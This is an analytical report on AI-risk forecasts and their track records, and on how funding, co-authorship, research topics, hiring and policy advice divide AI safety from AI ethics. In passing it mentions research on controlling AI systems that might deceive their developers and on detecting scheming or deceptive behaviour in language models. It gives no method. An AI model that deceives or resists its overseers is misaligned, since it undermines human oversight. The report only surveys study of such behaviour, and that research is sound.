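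The most informative summary of the imaginary panel is that half said about 0.1% and half said about 30%. For a panel with more varied answers, a histogram would summarize the answers well, or at least the median and the figures that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. Anyone who adds a pooled number should name the formula. Conditional forecasts help explain the gap between the two halves by showing whether they expect different speeds or see different dangers at the same speed.

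The institute's new dashboard, introduced in the same announcement, does some of this. It pools the forecasts of four leading AI models. On September 10, 2026, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high when they assumed that AI's abilities would improve more over the next six months than they forecast. Four AI models are a poor guide to the range of human opinion, but the layout would suit a human panel.

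Even when forecasters give similar numbers, their reasons can differ. In LEAP's fourth wave, some saw high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would raise companies' revenue without extra staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls these deep disagreements. A pooled forecast of the valuations would not show these differences.

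### Judging a forecast by its author's camp

Some people judge forecasts by the forecaster's camp. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article on the conservative American site Townhall, uses a mistake by Geoffrey Hinton to argue against AI doomerism. Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and has admitted he was wrong. His mistake is a fair reason to doubt his next forecast about jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, because AI could leave radiologists employed and still be impossible to control. This one article doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

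A person's camp is also a poor guide to their forecasting errors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists some of the most prominent public predictions about AI with their outcomes. By early September 2026 five had a result, and four of those were wrong: Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. All four men expected too much too soon, although AFP's guide puts Hinton and Amodei among the doomers and Altman's company in the middle.

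Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, examined 18 months of forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. The two reviews are compatible because the ledger collects bold claims by famous people, while Todd mostly reviewed what panels and researchers expected.

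Todd also scored his own forecasts. As a member of LEAP's panel, he had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but models had reached 94% by September. He did better on METR's measure of task length. He had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most forecasters expected, and that looked on track.

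Researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the results available so far from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

In the Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, 38 of which, out of 172, had been resolved by mid-2025. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI specialists were therefore less surprised by AI progress, but specialists in other subjects made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. For example, green hydrogen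 cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the specialists had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

People who worry about AI predicted benchmark results well in the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 forecasters, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter. Three quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

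| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
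| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |

The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were close on several benchmarks and far too low on revenue. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark they overestimated, so as a group they did not exaggerate the speed of progress. But those who expected machines able to do everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The small difference was well within chance, so the scores gave little reason to prefer either group's dates.

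The AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that their dates had changed little since then and that they felt somewhat more confident.

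Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with most of the acceleration due to AI. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, a result that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of its August model. The project's forecasters have a reputation for expecting too much too soon, but their scenario had underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by that date, which is the development that matters most to their argument.

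The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down and no such system appears that year, critics shouldn't count the forecast as a failure. This condition makes the forecast harder to score, and people who already distrust the project may see it as an excuse.

### Why accuracy about speed does not settle danger

If progress turns out to be rapid, the result favours Ben's judgment of speed over Ana's by three to one, because he gave it a 75% chance and she gave it 25%. Another forecaster, Dev, might also give rapid progress 75% but think it carries only a 1% risk of catastrophe, a tenth of Ben's estimate. Dev would earn the same score as Ben, so the result can't show which of them is right about danger.

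The tournament's results are consistent with this. Participants' accuracy on the questions that had answers showed almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risks. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and a test with only AI questions might give a different result.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, is more optimistic about short-term scores. It recommends tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and argues that knowing who predicts AI progress best is a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. It cites a 2021–2023 experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters still underestimated benchmark progress in the second year while machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved.

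This is a good argument for giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight on speed, and speed does affect danger. If their record persuades Ana to raise her chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, her total rises from 4% to 8%. But even if she became certain of rapid progress, her total would be only 10%. To go higher, she would have to decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than she now thinks, and benchmark scores give her little reason to.

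Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is not a practical test either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 and another gives 0.1%. If none has happened by then, the result favours the sceptic by only 99.9 to 90, or about 1.1 to one. Forecasters who see a large risk and those who see almost none can therefore both be wrong for years without the record showing it.

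Some forecasting questions fall between the speed of AI progress and catastrophe. AI Digest's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so in this case a mostly worried group underestimated a dangerous ability. A higher rating means that a model could help someone cause harm, but it is far from showing that anyone will, or that AI will act against people by itself.

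Evidence about actual harm may come sooner than evidence about catastrophe. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. It would also test some panellists' claim that smaller disasters lead governments to act before a larger one.

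The panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

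## Research priorities and funding

Labels could change what researchers study by changing who funds it. A foundation whose staff fear an AI catastrophe might ask for proposals about extinction. Researchers who share that fear would apply, others would look elsewhere, and a project that moderately interests both groups might go unfunded. Evidence supports parts of this account. Funders do act on their beliefs about AI, and most AI safety and AI ethics papers don't discuss the other field. But the studies that measured this separation did not track funding, so any link between the two is an inference.

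### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, so about a third went to AI safety.

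Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers.

Foundations that care more about present harms have pooled some of their money. In October 2025 ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million. *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research* (Klein, 2026) describes the pledge as a five-year commitment. According to *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Cummings, 2026), the coalition divided its first money in May 2026, giving $3 million to a public education project called AI Civics, setting aside $10 million for an open call, and making grants of $500,000 to organisations such as the AI Now Institute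 and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

The table combines these figures with estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security, field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advising donors; funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
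| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly existential risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |
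| Humanity AI | Launched in October | $18 million announced by May | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security |

Many of these figures are rough. The Longview estimate, for instance, is twice the growth in its published total over the first half of 2026. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

If Humanity AI spends its pledge evenly, it will give about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The real funding gap between AI ethics and AI safety is probably smaller, because Humanity AI's members also make their own grants and many ethics researchers have university salaries. Some safety research is also expensive for reasons unrelated to its popularity. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for computing power and competitive salaries.

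Governments spend more on AI research than any of these funders, but their totals don't separate safety or ethics from other AI research. Granted's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) puts the US federal government's core AI research budget for 2025 at $3.3 billion, including $494 million from the National Science Foundation.

Companies and government safety institutes also influence research by deciding which dangers to test for. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, notes that AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to act when a model becomes too dangerous, concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Most frameworks, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, do not commit the company to act if its model discriminates. Silva argues that the frameworks determine which tests developers build, and that the tests then influence which research can get funding and publication.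 This is plausible, but Silva measured only what researchers published.

### Do funders sort by camp?

Beliefs about AI affect how funders spend their money. Coefficient Giving says it has sped up its grantmaking partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, sooner than many experts had expected. One of its teams plans specifically for that possibility, while the others plan for a range of arrival dates. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Its head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer. The documented influence is therefore a belief about timing, which people in both camps can share.

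The doomer and accelerationist labels fit these funders poorly. An accelerationist funder would give grants to speed up AI, which companies and investors already pay for. Schmidt Sciences comes closest to this, but it also funds safety research. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt grants of $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, and of $50,000 to $750,000 for alternatives to the chips AI now runs on. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, but also AI that improves health care.

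The older split between safety and ethics fits the funding better. According to Cummings, Humanity AI doesn't fund technical alignment research and mostly funds projects on accountability, work and civil rights. There are exceptions on both sides. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call offering $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries. Critics often accuse the safety field of ignoring this concern, although even the full $30 million would equal only about 3% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation covers both bioweapons and children's wellbeing, and Macroscopic's interest in AI welfare belongs to neither field.

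### The language of calls for proposals

Funders' calls for proposals reflect their beliefs. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance research, as copied on Longterm Wiki, lists "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among extreme risks. The funder acknowledges that researchers still debate the nature and extent of these risks, so applicants did not have to be certain of catastrophe. Humanity AI wants to hear from organisations close to the people AI affects.

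In an article on the website of a company that sells help with grant applications, Cummings advises people applying to Humanity AI to describe their work in terms of its five areas and to avoid the language of technical AI safety. This shows that at least one adviser expects vocabulary to matter. But a researcher can describe the same project in two ways, so a change of wording doesn't necessarily mean a change in what someone studies.

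Calls for proposals may also matter less than they did. Coefficient Giving's governance call closed in January 2026, and staff planned to spend more time looking for gaps to fill, according to an explanation reproduced by Granted. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This makes individual grantmakers' views and contacts more important, which could favour insiders, but the process can also bring in outsiders quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

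### What safety leaders would fund

If fear of rogue AI drove the safety field's priorities, its leaders would presumably want to spend more on preventing an AI takeover. The organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked the attendees whose extinction-risk estimates appear earlier in this report how the field should change its spending, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

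| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the long-run future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk from misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

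The leaders also chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more money. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by only 15%. Leaders may still consider it important but think it already has a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, made its largest AI safety grant for technical research, so it does not simply follow the average opinion of the field's leaders.

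One critic said that the organisers had recommended memos that promoted the danger of human takeovers. The organisers replied that attendees had chosen most of the prominent memos by voting, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The questions were also ambiguous, because respondents could assume either a fixed budget, which forced them to answer "less" to something, or a growing one, which let them answer "more" to everything.

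Slowing AI down, the issue that most clearly divides doomers from accelerationists, had no category of its own. One leader said they would have added it and given it "much more". Most of the choices were about which danger to prevent and how. The top choice, preventing powerful people from misusing AI, is also a concern of the field's critics in AI ethics.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that contained words from a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms and that an AI model judged to be mainly about either subject. They called a paper pure safety if all its matching words came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list,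 and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% were mixed.

They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field, a measure network researchers call homophily. If safety and ethics authors had teamed up without regard to field, that share would have been about half.

The result probably overstates the separation. In the network, 51% of authors were mixed, meaning their papers contained words from both lists. If Roytburg and Miller applied their definitions as written, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17% of links that cross between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors whom the analysis assigned to one field or the other.

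The method also makes co-authors look alike, because it labels people by their joint papers. Two people who have only written with each other always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links at random, but neither test corrects for this.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

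The study is good evidence that people tend to co-author papers with others who use the same vocabulary, but weaker evidence of two isolated communities. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, university departments and funding streams. They did not test these explanations, and people may simply choose co-authors with the same training.

### What safety papers are about

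Funders' fear of extinction does not seem to determine what safety researchers study, since most of their papers are about other problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, found by searching two academic databases up to November 1, 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. They sorted the dangers the papers addressed into eight types. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning whether a system still works when its data are messy or unusual. Other groups covered attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring, and agents that do dangerous things while learning. Papers on existential risk were a small part of the smallest group, which was about undesirable behaviour.

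In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. She compares the field to aviation and nuclear safety, where engineers learned from failures and gradually improved their rules.

Some of this breadth probably comes from the search method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on messy data whose authors may not think of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out most preprints, research that companies publish themselves, and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

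Silva's larger and newer study used a narrower definition of safety and still found little work on catastrophic risks. Silva used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted only work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems as safety research. Safety grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Interpretability (studying how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risks, or controlling AI systems that might resist.

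Silva's count also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, so the true share is probably higher. Concern about catastrophe can also motivate an interpretability paper, since finding out what a model is really doing would help people catch one that was deceiving them. Both studies suggest that a funder worried about catastrophe can pay for research that is useful to people who aren't, but neither shows who paid for these papers.

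### Work between the fields

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for work that connects AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from laboratories' websites. An AI model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. It scored 95.4% of the papers low on both, a pattern that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Only 59 papers seriously connected the two fields.

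This "disengagement" need not be deliberate, since someone writing about a particular attack on image classifiers has little reason to discuss fairness. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's basic approach, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers. The scores are uncertain because the model and the human annotators agreed only moderately until the humans read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

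The two fields share problems, including how to explain AI decisions, how to design honest benchmarks and how to govern AI. They meet most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. As an example of work that could fall between them, Silva cites several papers which found that filters and training intended to make language models less harmful treated some users unfairly, especially speakers of African American English. This is a fault in a safety measure, but the papers presented it as an ethics problem. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. Some of this gap is inevitable because Silva's definitions usually put social bias under ethics, but Silva also separately checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers on race and found that only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

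These papers were published, so at least some work between the fields finds a sponsor. To know how much work is missing, we would need a count of the proposals that funders on both sides rejected, and no such count exists.

### The case for specialised funding

Funders who disagree about what matters may be right to pay for different things. Suppose one funder thinks a safety project is worth 10 and an ethics project is worth 1, and another thinks the reverse. If each can afford only one project and pays for its favourite, the two projects together are worth 11 to each funder.

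Now suppose that both funders value a joint project, which combines safety and ethics, at 5. Two joint projects would be worth 10 to each funder, which is less than the 11 each gets if both specialise, so they should specialise. But if they value a joint project at 6, two would be worth 12, and both funders would be better off funding joint work. Neither has a reason to do so alone, because each values its own specialised project at 10 and a joint project at only 6, whatever the other funder does. Good joint projects could therefore go unfunded even though neither funder has made a mistake, and the funders would need an agreement to fix this.

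Specialisation also helps grantmakers judge proposals, because they know the field well, and two separate fields are less likely to make the same mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more work on shared problems but warn that merging the communities might not be desirable, because it could end independent lines of inquiry. Some people argue that fear of extinction directs attention and money to the most important problems. Kasirzadeh replies that this does harm if it crowds out other approaches or makes the public distrust AI policy.

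One funder can also support several worldviews without mixing them. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expanded its giving to global health and farm animal welfare as well as to AI safety. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. Separate budgets keep arguments for one cause from reducing the funding for another, but work that belongs to two causes may not have a budget.

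### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harm that AI is doing now. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that this would be true if the total attention and money for the dangers of AI were fixed, since more for safety would leave less for ethics. But warnings about extinction might also make people take every danger of AI more seriously, which could bring more attention and money to ethics too. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with the safety side, cites two early studies that lean towards this second possibility, but says that neither is conclusive.

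Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

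The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the next, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

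This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about funding. Someone can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

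Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question whether talk of extinction caused the shift in attention. ChatGPT could have increased both investment in AI and fear of it. The growth in safety research is hard to interpret for the same reason. It accelerated after 2023, when extinction warnings became prominent and powerful language models became widely available.

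The available totals do not show that ethics research shrank. In Silva's data, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, keeping up with the growth of the conferences as a whole. Ethics papers' share did fall at the machine-learning and language conferences, where safety grew fastest. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI also made their pledge more than two years after the warnings of 2023, so the money for work on present harms was not fixed. This evidence does not show how much funding ethics research would have received without the warnings. A better test would be to check whether individual funders cut their grants for work on bias or labour when they began to pay for AI safety.

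## Hiring and policy advice

A person's label as a doomer or accelerationist can come up when they apply for a job or advise a senator. Since 2023, journalists have described several public appointments and advisory posts that critics attacked because the person supposedly belonged to one of the camps. The journalists documented the attacks well but reported much less about their effects.

### Disputes over the American AI safety institute

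In November 2023 the US government set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. In early 2024 it prepared to hire Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who puts p(doom) at about 50%. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Longtermism gives priority to humanity's long-term future.

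The story relied on at least two anonymous sources and named none of the staff who made the threats. It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who defended Christiano. He noted that President Biden's executive order on AI directed the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and he considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks.

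The appointment went ahead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Christiano as head of AI safety. Justen still described him as holding that job after the Trump administration had taken over and renamed the institute, so he kept the post despite the label, even under officials who mocked doomers.

The staff reportedly objected out of concern for scientific rigour, not out of an accelerationist worry about slowing AI down. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* framed the appointment in terms of camps, presenting it as part of a pattern of influence by effective altruists and calling Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, a "key funder of AI doomerism".

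In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The following April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, and replaced him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

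Even if the Post is right, the objection may have been to the company rather than the camp. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. A government might avoid hiring from any company it is fighting in court. But officials had also attacked Anthropic as a doomer company. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accusing it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scared people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. The reports don't let us separate the two explanations.

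Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office and wasn't obviously in either camp. He resigned after three months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the director of NIST would fill in, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave no reason for Fall's departure. Disputes about camps therefore can't explain all of the turnover.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear that politics will influence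 its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

These cases might also discourage people from applying for such jobs or from saying what they think, but no survey in the earlier sections covered whether researchers had hidden their views or turned down a post because of how others might classify them. The anonymous sources in the Associated Press and VentureBeat reports showed caution about speaking to reporters, which is common in government, rather than fear of a label. The Associated Press's two sources, both former officials, asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

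### Paid advisers

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) is a detailed early account of advisers with ties to one side of the debate. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

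Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. A fellowship described this way could easily attract more worried applicants than unworried ones, even if it rejected no one for being unworried.

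Most of the critics in Politico's report came from the AI ethics side. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also opposed requiring a government licence to work on advanced AI, arguing that only a few large companies could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that such rules would burden those companies most and so help smaller ones.

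Positions on licensing did not match the supposed camps. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licences, and so had Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND and a prominent effective altruist. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because they looked like "picking winners", although Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in his company.

The network had access to congressional staff, but whether it had much power is less clear. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 staff members from both parties. Horizon's fellows worked under the supervision of senators' staff, and both supporters and critics of the network thought it had grown because Congress employed so few people with technical expertise. By August 2026 Congress had not passed a licensing law.

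Opponents also organised. In 2024 another Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described their loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta and including Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now said he would need to know what specific harm Congress was trying to stop. The lobbying may have changed his mind, or he may have been asking a reasonable question that advocates had not answered.

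In Britain, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) examined effective altruists on the government's AI taskforce and reported similar concerns about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. It named Christiano, among others. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. These ties are a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest, whatever Christiano thinks about extinction.

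By 2026 conservatives were making the same complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a nonprofit whose funder had also invested in Anthropic. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the campaign group Bull Moose Project, went much further. It attacks a "donor class" that includes Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, largely for giving to Democrats. Here the attack on doomer money has become partisan, and it applies to people with very different views about AI.

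### From speeches to policy

Officials in Trump's second term used the two-camp picture openly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He claimed that effective altruist donors had spent $1 billion on it. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

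The difference in public distrust of AI between China and the United States doesn't show that donors caused it, since the two countries also differ in their media, politics and economies. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that the donors talk about. If the donors' money had created the distrust, we would expect the public's fears to resemble the donors' more closely.

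For more than a year, the officials' camp predicted their actions well. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day in office. His administration removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI bills, and tried to stop all states from regulating AI.

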